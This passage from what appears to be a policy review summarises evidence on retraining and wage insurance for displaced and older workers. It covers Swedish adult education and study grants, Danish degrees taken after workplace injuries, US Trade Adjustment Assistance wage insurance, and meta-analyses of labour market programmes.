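From 1997 to 2002, as the economy recovered, Sweden paid for general schooling instead of training for particular jobs. The Adult Education Initiative, also called the Knowledge Lift, offered upper secondary courses mainly to people aged 25 to 55 who had left school early. It funded about 100,000 full-time places a year, more than 2% of the labor force. The same share of today's American labor force would be nearly four million people. Participants who qualified for unemployment benefit could study for up to a year on a grant equal to their benefit.

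With so many people studying at once, the program changes the job market for both participants and non-participants, so comparing the two groups does not give its full effect. Low-skilled workers who don't study face less competition for low-skilled jobs, while people who already had the qualifications face more for theirs. *The aggregate labor market effects of the Swedish knowledge lift program* (Albrecht, van den Berg and Vroman, 2008) accounts for this with a model of job search among workers with different skills, fitted to Swedish data from before the program. The model forecast a positive effect overall, with higher wages. The result is a forecast, and it depends on how many participants the schooling actually moved into a higher skill group.

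### People who studied in their forties and fifties

Stenberg, de Luna and Westerlund (2011), in *Does Formal Education for Older Workers Increase Earnings?*, used Swedish population registers to follow people who began formal education in 1994 or 1995, at ages 42 to 55. They matched these students with people of similar backgrounds, including health and earlier trouble in the job market, and compared how earnings changed in the two groups. The records ran from 1982 to 2007, covering twelve years of earnings before enrollment and about as many after.

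According to the published version of *Does Formal Education for Older Workers Increase Earnings?*, formal education raised women's earnings, especially for women with children, but its average effect on men's earnings was not statistically significant. The matching may have missed that mothers who planned to work longer hours once their children were older were more likely to enroll. Part of the women's gain would then have occurred without the courses. The result applies only loosely to displaced workers because the students chose to study and many had not lost a job.

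Governments have also argued for adult education on the grounds that it lengthens working lives. *Can adult education delay retirement from the labour market?* (de Luna, Stenberg and Westerlund, 2010) matched people who had taken adult education between 1986 and 1989 with people who had not, and used earnings records up to 2004 to see when each group stopped working. Upper secondary schooling completed at 42 or later made no difference to when men or women retired.

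University courses seem to have raised earnings more, but slowly. Stenberg and Westerlund, in *Flexibility at a cost*, studied people who entered higher education in 1992 or 1993 at ages 29 to 55 and followed them until 2011. The earnings gains were substantial but took about ten years to reach their full size, so someone who enrolled at 52 had only a few years to benefit from them.

### A study grant for people already in work

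Sweden's newest program is meant to reach people before they lose their jobs. Since October 2022, it has offered grants for studies that will strengthen a person's position in the labor market. The grant pays 80% of previous pay up to a cap and is open to people aged 27 to 62 who have worked at least eight of the past 14 years (Seim and Fredriksson 2024). Applicants must also have worked at least 12 of the past 24 months, which excludes many of the long-term unemployed.

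CSN, the Swedish student aid agency, runs the program and described its first two years in *Erfarenheter av omställningsstudiestöd* (2025). The grant covers up to 44 weeks of full-time study. People under 40 can use it only for courses of 80 weeks or less, while older people can also put it toward longer ones. In 2025 the cap was about 24,200 kronor a month before tax, so anyone who had earned more than about 30,000 kronor a month got less than 80% of their pay, and someone who had earned 40,000 got about 60%. Students can borrow to cover the rest, but only through the year they turn 60. *24 000 kronor för att byta yrke* (Habbe, 2026) puts the 2027 maximum at close to 24,000 kronor for every four weeks.

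By the end of 2024, 68,900 people had applied, far more than CSN had expected. Most didn't get the grant, although the approval rate rose in each of the first four rounds, according to CSN's figures.

| Applications received | Applicants | Approved, among those with a decision by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to March 2023 | 23,549 | 15% |
| April to September 2023 | 24,354 | 19% |
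| October 2023 to March 2024 | 15,071 | 25% |
| April to September 2024 | 21,926 | 34% |

In the first round, CSN mostly turned people down because the course they wanted was too long or too short. In the second, the most common reason was that the money for public-sector workers had run out. CSN can't move money between the budget's public-sector and private-sector shares. For courses starting in the second half of 2023, it could approve public-sector workers only if they had applied by 2 April, the day after applications opened, while private-sector money went unspent.

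The other big problem was slow decisions. Many courses began before CSN had answered, and applicants then either took ordinary student aid, which disqualified them from the grant, or gave up on the course. Refusals for never having registered for the course were more than twice as common among people aged 40 and over as among younger ones. Starting a course before knowing whether the money will come is harder for someone with a mortgage and a job to resign from or take leave from than for a 25-year-old. CSN expected waits to shorten in 2025, provided that Försäkringskassan, the social insurance agency that calculates each applicant's previous income, also worked faster. In 2026 the two agencies reported that they could find no further cost-effective way to cut the time between application and decision.

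The number of grants has grown but is still small. CSN paid 5,200 people in 2023 and 12,400 in 2024, in a country with more than five million workers. In 2024 it committed only half of the money set aside. Kollega's *Fler får studiestöd för att skola om sig* (2026) reported in October that approvals have risen a good deal since then, but that half of the budget still goes back to the treasury because too few eligible people apply. A recent change to the rules may help. For courses starting from July 2025, the government halved the amount a person must earn in a month for that month to count toward the eight years of work.

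An analysis published by SNS (2024), a Swedish research institute, found that applicants in the first two rounds were mostly highly educated and worked in occupations that AI was unlikely to take over. People with a higher risk of unemployment were only slightly more likely to apply. Those who got the grant had more education and a lower risk of unemployment than those CSN refused.

Many recipients would have studied without the grant. In CSN's survey of people who received it in 2023, only 33% said they would not, or probably would not, have started studying without it. CSN paid out about 500 million kronor in grants that year, or roughly 96,000 per student. If the survey answers are right, CSN spent three times that, about 290,000 kronor, for each person the grant brought into education, before counting savings on ordinary student aid. This cost may fall as the program matures, because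 many of the first recipients were already studying when it began.

Nobody yet knows how the grant affects earnings. The SNS analysis found that applicants' incomes developed similarly after they applied, whether or not they got the grant, but it covers only the first two rounds and a short time afterward. CSN found that just over half of those known to have finished their courses had changed industry. Their real wages had fallen by 6.3%, slightly less than the wages of employees in general, during a period of high inflation. CSN considered the follow-up too short, and the number of graduates too small, to judge the effect on pay.

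### Danish workers who took degrees after an accident

Denmark has much longer records of how degrees affect people who can't return to their old work. *Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2023) uses registers from 1995 to 2017 to study people with a lasting physical injury from an accident at work. The typical worker was a 43-year-old man with a vocational qualification and a steady, physically demanding job. On average, the injured workers permanently lost about 40% of their earnings.

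Most of the injured workers did not go back to school. Even among those whose earlier education gave them direct entry to college, only about 13% had started any degree within ten years of the accident, and hardly anyone took short courses. Those who did enroll mostly chose bachelor's programs of about four years that built on what they already knew, such as construction engineering for a builder, and more than 80% finished. Almost half of those injured at ages 20 to 25 went into higher education, compared with practically nobody over 50.

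Injured workers who enrolled differed from those who didn't in how badly they were hurt and what other work they could find, so Humlum and colleagues based their comparison on Danish admission rules. A qualified carpenter can go straight into a bachelor's program in construction architecture, while a landscape gardener has to spend three years in high school first. Workers had chosen their trades about 27 years before their accidents on average, so few would have chosen one with a future injury in mind. The researchers compared injured workers from trades with and without direct entry, and weighted them so that the two groups were alike in age, schooling, earnings, occupation and type of injury.

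Several checks suggest that the comparison is fair. The two groups had similar school grades at 16, and uninjured workers in both kinds of trade earned about the same. The groups also fared alike after temporary injuries, which led nobody to study. Injured workers over 55, who don't enroll whatever their trade, did equally well in both groups. If carpenters coped better than gardeners, some of these comparisons should have shown a difference.

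Ten years after the accident, workers with direct entry were about 10 percentage points more likely to have started a degree, 10 points less likely to be on disability benefits and 10 points more likely to be working. Their average earnings were higher by about 10% of what they had earned before. If direct entry affected only the people it led to study, those people gained about 10% / 0.10, or 100% of their old pay. They would have ended up entirely on disability benefits and earned nothing without a degree. With one, about 80% found work at pay averaging 25% above their old level, so average earnings across the whole group were 0.8 × 1.25, or 100%, of their old pay.

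The kind of job the course led to mattered a great deal. These results are for craft workers, such as carpenters, who could study for desk jobs. Injured care workers could directly enter degrees such as nursing, which is also hard physical work, and direct entry didn't improve their chances of employment.

Humlum and colleagues put the total surplus at about half a million dollars for someone injured at 32, the average age of people who studied because they had direct entry. The internal rate of return was 48% a year, about four times the usual estimates for young or displaced workers. Government spending on tuition and income support paid for itself four times over, through lower disability payments and higher tax revenue. The workers kept much less, because about 68% of their extra earnings went to tax or replaced benefits they would otherwise have drawn. Humlum and colleagues assumed in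 this calculation that the gain in the tenth year lasts until retirement.

The estimate leaves out health. In a later paper, *Reskilling and Resilience*, Humlum and Plato found that retraining prevented one case of depression for every three injured workers, and that the effect on their partners was just as large. Counting these benefits would add 83% to the direct gain in earnings.

### What the Danish study implies for people in their forties

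Only about 6% of those injured between 40 and 50 took a degree. Humlum and colleagues estimate that public support would pay for itself for about 34% of them, and that the next person to enroll would gain about $75,000 over a lifetime. Student counselors and caseworkers told the researchers that older workers often don't know which courses are open to them. Humlum and colleagues couldn't rule out that studying is more unpleasant at 45, in which case some people may be right to stay away.

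This is the most hopeful estimate in the literature for middle-aged workers, but it rests on a strong assumption. Too few people in their forties enrolled to measure their gains directly, so Humlum and colleagues used differences in age and distance from a college to estimate how the gain shrinks as more people enroll. They assumed that if the same share of each age group enrolled, the last person to join would gain as much per year at 48 as at 28, but for fewer years. That would be false if employers were reluctant to hire 52-year-old graduates. The results barely changed when they used distance alone or age alone, but the margins of error are wide, especially for workers' own gains.

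People over 50 have too few working years left to recover the cost of a four-year degree. Humlum and colleagues judge that the low enrollment of workers aged 55 to 65 is already close to the best rate.

### Is losing an ability like losing an occupation to a machine?

Humlum thinks the findings carry over to automation and trade. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should We Pay Coal Miners to Go to College?* (2025), he described the accidents as a way to study a broader shift from manual to office work, and said that better chances to retrain would have been a good response to the jobs Americans lost to Chinese imports. A carpenter with a ruined back and a machinist replaced by a robot have both lost their old way of earning a living, and both may have useful knowledge of their industry. The injured workers who succeeded drew on that knowledge, and Humlum noted that none of them went from manual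 work into programming.

Displaced workers may gain much less from retraining than injured workers did, because their earnings largely recover without it. In Denmark, workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs at first earned 16% less than similar workers, but Humlum and colleagues found that the gap had shrunk to 4% ten years later. Few of these workers went to college. If they had, and had ended up earning 100% of their old pay on average, as the injured workers did, they would have gained about 4% of that pay, compared with 100% for the injured workers. They would also have given up several years' wages to study. Even if all of them had found jobs paying 25% more than their old ones, the gain would have been under 30%.

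Humlum and colleagues reached a similar result for healthy workers. If the same people had studied before they were hurt, their lifetime income would have stayed about the same, and the government would have lost a further 60 cents on each dollar it spent. Humlum doesn't recommend sending employed carpenters to engineering school. Displaced workers fall somewhere between healthy and injured workers. A 45-year-old with a good chance of another decent job is closer to the healthy group, and someone who would otherwise never work again is closer to the injured group. Humlum points out that many Americans who lost jobs to Chinese competition are now on disability benefits, and for them the comparison with injured workers may be a good one.

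AI also leaves different jobs open than an injury does. The injured Danish workers moved into desk jobs such as construction architect, and Humlum says construction architects usually sit at a computer making calculations. A back injury doesn't make that work less valuable, but AI may. An office worker displaced by AI would need to move out of desk work or into desk work that AI does badly, and the Danish study didn't test either.

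The number of people retraining at once also matters. Accidents injure about 0.6% of Danish workers a year, in many trades and places. Humlum and colleagues modeled a large expansion of retraining and found that it would not lower wages enough to change their conclusions, partly because injured workers are a small part of the labor force. But if a machine replaced most of the people in one occupation within a few years, they would be looking for college places and new jobs all at once.

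## Wage insurance for workers over 50

Wage insurance helps displaced workers take jobs they can get now, rather than funding retraining. If the new job pays less than the old one, the government makes up part of the difference for a limited time. Economists have proposed this in the United States since the 1980s, and in 2002 Congress added a small pilot to Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for older workers, who were less likely to retrain.

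### How the American payment worked

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered wage insurance to workers who were at least 50, had lost a job at a certified plant, and had taken a lower-paid job with a different firm. They didn't have to retrain. The government paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. For most of the program's life, payments could not total more than $10,000, and workers earning more than $50,000 in the new job were ineligible. Few workers used the pilot version, which required them to find a job within 26 weeks and give up TAA's training and extended unemployment pay. Congress replaced it in 2009 with a looser version, which closed to new workers along with the rest of TAA in 2022.

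*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) gives the example of a worker whose pay falls from $50,000 a year to $40,000. Wage insurance pays half the gap, $5,000 a year, so the worker's income is $45,000 while the payments last. After two years, the worker has received $10,000, the most the rules allowed. Someone who took a job at $30,000 would reach that limit after one year. About 85% of recipients never reached it, and the average recipient got about $5,600.

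The two years began when the worker started a new job or used up ordinary unemployment benefits, whichever came first. A worker who found a job six months after those benefits ran out could claim for only a year and a half. State officials checked pay stubs and paid the worker directly, so employers generally didn't know which of their staff received the money.

The payment is small compared with the loss. If the worker in the example is 50 and stays in the $40,000 job until 65, they lose $150,000 in pay, even if the old wage would never have risen. Wage insurance replaces $10,000 of that. It can do much more only if it also changes how people look for work. In theory, workers should search harder and accept offers they would otherwise have refused, because the subsidy makes low-paid jobs worth more. But they may settle for worse jobs and be stuck in them when the payments stop.

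### Workers just above and just below 50

Hyman, Kovak and Leive used the age limit to test this. They linked TAA petitions to Census Bureau earnings records for 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms, most of whom lost their jobs between 2009 and 2013. About 28,000 of them worked at plants with approved petitions. These workers were 45 on average, had spent seven years with the employer and had earned about $45,000 a year. All of them could get TAA training and extended unemployment pay, but only those aged 50 or over could get wage insurance. A worker who lost a job at 49 could qualify on turning 50, so the researchers left out people who reached that age soon after the layoff.

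Workers become eligible for wage insurance at 50, but the rules for federal disability benefits also loosen at that age, which leads some people to stop working and could hide a gain from wage insurance. The researchers therefore did the same comparison for the 48,500 workers whose petitions the Labor Department had denied. These workers faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance at any age. Subtracting the change at 50 among denied workers from the change among approved workers should leave the effect of wage insurance. The table shows this calculation using outcomes two years after the job loss.

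| Outcome | Change at 50, petition approved | Change at 50, petition denied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share working | +8.8 points | −7.7 points | about 16.5 points |
| Earnings as a share of old pay | +7.0 points | −7.1 points | about 14 points |

Over the first two years, eligibility raised the share of people working by 8 to 17 percentage points. The gain then shrank and had disappeared after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 more in total, not counting the subsidy, or about 27% more than the $68,630 average for workers just too young to qualify. These are the effects of being eligible, whether or not a worker received a payment. Some people may have searched harder because of the offer and found a job that paid too much to qualify.

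Almost half of the employment effect in the table comes from the drop among denied workers, so the estimate depends heavily on whether looser disability rules caused that drop. Hyman and colleagues checked this at 55, when the disability rules loosen again but wage insurance doesn't change. Employment and earnings among approved workers fell at that age by about as much as they had among denied workers at 50, which supports the explanation. The gain is smaller but still visible without the denied workers. A chart in NBER's research summary *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) shows it as roughly $10,000 over four years.

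The main results come from the half of approved petitions where a statistical model predicted the highest use of the program. The researchers restricted the sample this way because a survey had found that only 53% of eligible workers knew wage insurance existed. With looser or stricter cutoffs, the estimated gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000.

### A faster return to work, with no better jobs

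Eligible workers' first spell without work was about three months shorter than the 18 months typical of workers just under 50. Over four years, they spent 1.26 fewer quarters out of work. People who found work earned about $7,900 in their first full quarter back and $9,900 in their last one on record, so 1.26 extra quarters of work would be worth about $10,000 to $12,500. That is close to the researchers' estimate that about two-thirds of the $18,260 earnings gain, or roughly $12,200, came from more time in work. The rest came from higher earnings among people with jobs, mainly in the fourth year.

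Wage insurance did not noticeably change the kind of job people found. Eligible workers were no more likely to find work eventually, and their starting pay was about the same. They worked for firms of similar size and age, and they were no more likely to change county. Well over half of the workers changed industry, but just as many did so without wage insurance. Some supporters had hoped the subsidy would help people move into growing industries and learn on the job.

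Workers eligible for wage insurance accepted lower offers but did not end up with lower pay, which Hyman and colleagues attribute to the fact that the longer people are out of work, the less the jobs they find tend to pay. An eligible worker might accept a job after three months that pays less than they had hoped for, while a similar worker who holds out for nine months finds that offers have got worse. Accepting lower offers reduces starting pay, but finding work sooner raises it, and the two effects roughly cancel out. A model of job search built on this idea could reproduce the small change in starting pay, but it predicted that wage insurance would shorten the first spell out of work by only about half a quarter, compared with the full quarter the researchers measured. The measured effect is imprecise enough to be consistent with the smaller figure, so the true effect may be smaller than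 the headline result.

### Why it could pay for itself

Hyman and colleagues estimate that the government gained $10,818 per eligible worker over four years, before program costs. Slightly more than half came from lower unemployment benefit payments, and the rest came from taxes on the extra earnings. The wage insurance payments cost about $2,970 per eligible worker, assuming everyone who knew about the program collected the average amount, and administration cost about $149. This left a net gain of about $7,700 per eligible worker. The researchers still found a net gain when they counted only approved workers, whose earnings rose less.

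The savings on benefits might not carry over to other displaced workers. TAA extended unemployment pay, so getting people back to work sooner saved more. An earlier return to work would save nothing on benefits that had already run out. But the taxes on the extra earnings alone came to roughly $5,000 per eligible worker, more than the program cost. The model also suggests that the effect on time out of work would be at most 7% smaller with ordinary unemployment benefits.

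### Wage insurance and training in Virginia

*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) compared two age groups of TAA workers in Virginia. About half of the 2,030 people in the sample had lost their jobs at 45 to 49, and the rest at 50 to 54. They had been with their employers for more than 16 years on average, and nearly 70% had no education beyond high school.

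In the younger group, about 80% took training, extended unemployment pay or other standard TAA benefits, and 5% got wage insurance, mostly people who had been 49 when they lost their jobs. In the older group, about 60% used the standard benefits and about 30% got wage insurance. The table shows how the older group did compared with the younger one, according to the appendix to a preliminary version of *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*. Standard errors are in parentheses.

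| Older group compared with younger group | First three years | Years four to six |
|---|---|---|
| Share working | +3.5 points (1.8) | +0.7 points (2.5) |
| Earnings as a share of old pay | 0.0 points (1.9) | −5.8 points (3.0) |
| Earnings plus wage insurance payments, as a share of old pay | +0.9 points (1.9) | −5.8 points (3.0) |

The older workers went back to work a little sooner, and after three years the two groups were about equally likely to have a job. Neither group got back to its old pay within six years. Because TAA training substantially raised earnings in Hyman's earlier study, the researchers suggest that wage insurance and training may have similar effects. If so, wage insurance is the better use of public money because it costs less. TAA as a whole spent about $27,000 per worker served between 2009 and 2022, mostly on training and extended unemployment pay, compared with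 an average of $5,600 per wage insurance recipient.

Earnings in the later years were only roughly similar, though. The older group was 25 percentage points more likely to get wage insurance, and its earnings were 5.8 points lower as a share of old pay. If wage insurance caused that whole gap, each extra recipient lost about 23% of their old pay. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because people in their fifties tend to earn less after a job loss than people in their forties, whatever help they get. The later study of 76,500 workers showed that this decline with age can hide a jump at exactly 50. But the Virginia figures are too imprecise to rule out that training leads to higher earnings than wage insurance in the long run.

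Both studies compare workers who could choose between wage insurance and training with workers who could choose only TAA's standard help. Neither compares people who got wage insurance with people who trained. The $18,260 is therefore what wage insurance added for people who could already train for free. Some of the early gain may be due to the younger workers being in class, and most of the gains from TAA training in Hyman's earlier study came later than the four years the wage insurance study covers.

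For a 50-year-old who can find a lower-paid job fairly soon, the evidence favors taking it with a subsidy over the courses Trade Adjustment Assistance offered, at least for the first four years. It doesn't show which is better over the following ten. Four years may be most of a 60-year-old's remaining career, but the gain was measured in people of about 50, and a 60-year-old who could retire might respond less to the subsidy.

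### Weaker results in Canada and Germany

Two earlier programs with similar aims did much less. Their rules differed from the American ones in ways that may explain why.

| | United States, from 2009 | Canada, 1995–96 trial | Germany, 2003–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 50 and over | no minimum of 50 | 50 and over |
| Share of the pay gap covered | 50% | 75% | 50% of the gap in take-home pay, then 30% in the second year |
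| Longest payment period | 2 years | 2 years from the date of the offer | 2 years |
| Main obstacle | must come from a certified plant | full-time job within 26 weeks | must apply before starting the job |

Canada tested its version of wage insurance in a randomized trial. *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* (Voyer, 2010) reports that the trial enrolled 8,144 people who had permanently lost a job after at least three years of continuous employment. Half were offered the supplement, but only about two in ten of that half received it, mainly because six in ten didn't find a job in time. Recipients got an average of C$8,705.

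The offer raised the share of people who found full-time work within six months by 4.4 percentage points. Fifteen months after the lottery, however, average earnings were 4.6% lower among people with the offer, perhaps because a few had taken lower-paid jobs than they otherwise would have. The offer didn't reduce unemployment benefit payments, so it cost the government a net $1,340 per person. In group interviews, workers said the supplement didn't make them search harder or start sooner, but did lead them to consider entry-level jobs.

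Voyer concluded that a supplement like this is unlikely to speed up the return to work by much, though it can compensate people who have lost a lot. He thought it might suit older workers for whom retraining isn't realistic, and suggested combining it with job-search assistance. He warned that it would do little where even low-paid jobs are scarce.

Germany's program paid modest amounts. *Randomizing information on a targeted wage support program for older workers* (Van den Berg, Homrighausen and Stephan, 2016) describes a single worker whose monthly pay fell from €4,000 to €3,500 before tax. Take-home pay fell by €223, and the subsidy replaced half of that, about €111 a month, in the first year. Fewer than 10,000 people had used the program by 2006, and many eligible workers had never heard of it.

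The researchers sent a brochure about the subsidy to a random sample of unemployed men, which raised the share who knew about the program by about 20 percentage points. Men aged 50 to 54 claimed the subsidy more often but did not find more work, and in the short run they did worse, possibly because they became choosier about jobs. Men aged 55 to 59 were about 4 percentage points more likely to find a new job in the medium run. The brochure made no difference to men over 60. The trial is a weak test of the subsidy itself, because most men who received the brochure learned nothing new from it.

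Hyman and colleagues think the American program did better than the Canadian one partly because it had neither a 26-week deadline nor a requirement to apply in advance. More than 40% of eligible Americans who found work took longer than 26 weeks, so a Canadian-style deadline would have excluded them. The American pilot had the same deadline and also attracted few people. But the Canadian result comes from a lottery, which is a stronger design than the American study's age cutoff adjusted for disability rules, and the Canadian subsidy covered a larger share of the wage gap. The Canadian result is a good reason to doubt that an American program with different rules, or for different workers, would do as well as the one for trade-displaced workers.

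### What might change in a larger program

Fewer than 0.3% of Americans filing new unemployment claims qualified for TAA wage insurance, so employers had no reason to consider it when setting pay. *Wage Insurance* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024) warns that this could change if every displaced worker qualified. If an employer who would have paid $40,000 instead offers $38,000 to someone who used to earn $50,000, the worker's subsidy rises from $5,000 to $6,000. The employer saves $2,000, the worker loses only $1,000, and taxpayers cover the other $1,000. Competition between employers would limit this, but nobody has measured by how much.

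The study's estimate that the program paid for itself also omits crowding out, which would reduce the government's tax gains. This was probably a minor problem because so few people were eligible. It would matter more in a program for workers displaced by AI, such as the one economist Robert Litan proposed in 2026, if many of them sought the same lower-paid jobs at once.

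## What the studies show together about age and program design

Evaluators have rarely tested occupational training on people over 50 alone. The table lists results for adults of mixed ages first, then the four that cover only older groups. Lottery results are averages for everyone offered a place, except in Israel, where the figure covers people who took part.

| Program | Ages | Help and its length | Comparison | Effect on earnings | Cost per person |
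|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish degrees after an injury | 32 on average | Degree, about 4 years | Admission rules | About +100% of old pay after 10 years | Repaid four times over |
| WorkAdvance, four US sites | 34 on average | Employer-linked course, 2 to 32 weeks | Lottery | +13% in years 2 and 3 | $5,200 to $6,700 |
| Project QUEST, San Antonio | 18 to 64 | College, 23 months on average | Lottery | +15% to 20% in years 9 to 14 | $14,400 to $16,244 |
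| Ohio colleges | 36 on average | College courses, length varied | Matching | +6% in years 3 and 4 | About $3,000 in lost pay, plus teaching |
| Houston men | Median 38 | Job-search assistance, then about 23 weeks of classes for some | Lottery | +$320 in year 1 (+$403 without courses) | $2,981 to $3,381 ($1,460 to $2,072 without courses) |
| New Orleans Career Pathways | About 40 on average | Employer-linked course, 2 to 4 months | Lottery | +12% after training | — |
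| Workforce Investment Act vouchers | Adults of all ages | Course of the person's choice | Lottery | No detectable gain over 30 months | — |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance, Hyman | 44 on average | Up to 2 years | Lenient officials | About +$50,000 over 10 years | About $27,000 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance, Mathematica | 16 to 80 | 49 weeks on average | Matching | −$3,300 in year 4 | About $27,000 |
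| Washington State colleges | 35 and over | One year of credits | Similar workers' earnings | +7% for men, +10% for women | $8,000 for teaching, plus up to $12,350 in lost pay for men |
| Swedish adult education | 42 to 55 | Formal education, length varied | Matching | Gain for women, none detected for men | — |
| Israeli job-search program | 45 to 63 | 10 to 12 weekly meetings, no occupational training | Lottery | +52% for men after 18 months, none detected for women | About $1,100 |
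| US wage insurance | 50 and over | Pay subsidy for up to 2 years, no training | Age cutoff | +$18,260 over 4 years | About $3,100 |

The amounts in the table aren't comparable enough to rank the programs, because they come from different decades and each study measured earnings at a different point. The table does show how little evidence there is on older workers. Two of the four results for older groups involve no occupational training. A third covers Swedish students, many of whom had not lost a job, and the fourth covers Washington trainees, who were about 44 on average. None of these studies used a lottery to test occupational training on a group made up only of people over 50.

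### Pooled results for training and job-search assistance

The meta-analysis *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) pooled 857 estimates from 207 evaluations of training, job-search assistance, subsidized jobs and similar programs to find patterns that no single study could show. The table shows the average effect, in percentage points, on the share of participants in work, with the number of estimates in parentheses.

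| | Up to 1 year after the program | 1 to 2 years after | More than 2 years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | +2.0 (90) | +6.6 (92) | +6.7 (35) |
| Job-search assistance | +1.2 (16) | +2.0 (13) | +1.1 (7) |
| All programs, mixed ages | +1.7 (71) | +6.7 (84) | +10.5 (51) |
| All programs, under 25 only | +2.9 (34) | +2.7 (29) | +0.2 (5) |
| All programs, 25 and over only | +0.1 (36) | +4.5 (30) | +4.6 (12) |

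Job-search assistance has a small effect that stays about the same, while the effect of training grows after the first year. Because the figures in each column come from different studies, Card and colleagues also followed the same programs over time. Between the first and second periods, the effect of training grew by 3.2 points and that of job-search assistance by 0.3.

These averages overstate the benefit of training because they measure outcomes only from the end of the program, which leaves out the pay lost during the course. They also cover only employment, not the lower pay in the next job that makes up most of a long-tenured worker's loss.

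*What Works for Active Labor Market Policies?* (Levy Yeyati, Montané and colleagues, 2025) pooled 668 estimates, all from studies that assigned people to programs by lottery. The median effect on earnings was 7.7% for vocational training and close to zero for job-search assistance. However, the average age across the 102 programs was 27.7, and about half were in poorer countries. The Israeli result for men in their fifties shows that job-search assistance can raise pay, at least for experienced professionals.

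Card and colleagues report that programs do less for older participants, but their older group includes everyone 25 and over, so the finding can't be used to compare a 28-year-old with a 58-year-old. Age alone can't explain the pattern either. If it did, the gain for a group that mixes people under and over 25 would fall between the gains for the two separate groups. But from the second year on, both separate groups did worse than the mixed one. Programs that serve a single age group, or report on one separately, probably differ from the others in ways besides age.

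The one meta-analysis limited to people over 50, Orfao and Malo's *Are active labour market policies effective for the older unemployed?* (2021), rests on little evidence. Only six of 20 candidate studies met its requirements, and those six, mostly from Austria, Belgium, Germany and Switzerland, supplied 82 estimates. Training raised the chance of finding a job by 2.4 percentage points, and training combined with counselling and job-search assistance raised it by 1.7 points. Public job-creation schemes lowered it by 3.9 points.

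Orfao and Malo weighted each estimate by its precision, so a few large studies can dominate the average. Their narrow margins of error probably understate the uncertainty, because each study contributed about 14 estimates that are likely to share the same flaws. Results also differed widely by method. For all programs together, difference-in-differences studies averaged a gain of 1.6 points, while matching studies averaged a loss of 3.6. The methods were applied to different countries and programs, so it isn't possible to tell from six studies whether the method itself caused the gap.

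More recent reviews are mildly favorable to training but include little about age. Di Pietro (2025), in *Labour market effects of training programmes in the EU*, pooled 379 estimates and found moderate average gains that were larger in the longer term. The European Commission's *Meta-analysis of the European Social Fund counterfactual impact evaluations* (2026) puts the average effect of EU-funded programs on employment at 6.5 points. Employment subsidies had the largest effect, at 14.6 points, while public employment programs lowered employment by 4.8 points. The OECD's *Evaluation of training programmes for unemployed workers in Slovenia* found that training helped jobseekers across age groups. Training also reduced moves between occupations, so the courses may have mostly helped people return to familiar work.

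### Why results may be weaker at older ages

The same earnings gain is worth less when a worker has a short remaining career. In Washington State, older men gained about as much from each college credit as younger men, but the return to society was much lower. In the pooled results, the effect of training also takes a year or more to build, so someone who retires three years after a course has little time to benefit from the higher earnings. This is the best-supported of the four explanations because it depends mainly on when people retire.

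Older people also train less. *Mind the skills gap* (Yanatma, 2025) reports that, according to the OECD, workers aged 55 to 65 are falling behind in training. *Promoting the labour force participation and employment of older people*, a European Commission review, finds that older people complete fewer hours of education and training than younger people. It adds that their jobs match their skills better, so some may have less reason to train until they lose the job. In Washington, older displaced workers enrolled in college less often than younger ones.

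There is less evidence that older people drop out more. A third of Washington's older trainees stopped after one course, but younger trainees may have done the same. Low enrollment means a program reaches fewer people, but it could raise the average gain if the people who sign up are mainly those with the most to gain.

Employers may be reluctant to hire older applicants. In *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, Neumark, Burn and Button (2015) tested this by sending employers more than 40,000 made-up job applications that differed mainly in the applicant's age and comparing how many got a reply. They found strong evidence of discrimination against older women, especially those near retirement age. The evidence for men was considerably weaker after they corrected for biases in the usual design of such experiments.

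The résumé experiment doesn't establish that discrimination makes training less effective. Evaluators compare trainees with untrained people of the same age, who face the same employers, so the gain from a course shrinks only if employers also discount an older applicant's new qualification. That could easily happen when a 58-year-old applies for a beginner's job alongside 25-year-olds, but the experiment didn't test it. In Israel, older women gained nothing from better search methods, which is consistent with employers holding them back. But Orfao and Malo found that programs for people over 50 had slightly better results for women than for men.

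Courses may also suit older workers badly. Houston offered training in automotive electronics and air conditioning to men who had mostly held white-collar jobs. Wandner, Balducchi and O'Leary (2015), in *Selected Public Workforce Development Programs in the United States*, noted that the roughly 2,500 US public job centers had no staff dedicated to placing older jobseekers and had replaced much of their personal help with automated self-service. They recommended more one-to-one counselling and asked evaluators to sample extra older workers to make results by age more reliable. Israel's program was designed for experienced people and helped the men, but its evaluation had no comparison group taking a standard course. None of the evaluations in the table randomly assigned older workers to either a standard course or one designed for their age.

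### Which claims about design have had a direct test

The Houston trial and the Workforce Investment Act evaluation tested whether training adds anything to job-search assistance. Each used a lottery to offer some people both and others only the assistance, which costs less, and neither detected an extra gain from training. Most other claims about good program design come from comparing programs that differ in many ways at once.

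The studies don't show whether longer courses work better, because none of the trials in the table randomly assigned people to a short or long version of the same course. Project QUEST's 23-month courses still raised pay more than a decade later, but a 15-week course at Per Scholas in the Bronx also raised earnings for years, at about half the cost. In Washington's colleges, people who completed more credits gained more, although they had chosen how long to study. In meta-analyses, Card and colleagues found no advantage for programs longer than nine months, while Levy Yeyati and colleagues found larger gains from longer vocational courses.

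The case for employer links is stronger, because several programs built around them raised pay in studies that assigned places by lottery. Those studies tested whole packages of screening, training, coaching and introductions to employers, so they can't show how much the links contributed. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' data, vocational courses aimed at one industry were more likely to produce a statistically significant gain, but their estimated gains were about 9 percentage points smaller, a difference that was at best marginally significant.

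Screening has the least direct support, because the American sector trials have no results for the applicants whom staff rejected. Choosing promising trainees can also make a program look better than it is. *Which training leads to employment* compared types of training for unemployed people in Flanders, Belgium. For one form of workplace training, employers picked jobseekers with relatively strong profiles. After the researchers adjusted for this, the training had a moderate, short-lived benefit. Another form of workplace training did better, which suggests that learning on the job can help apart from any effect of selection.

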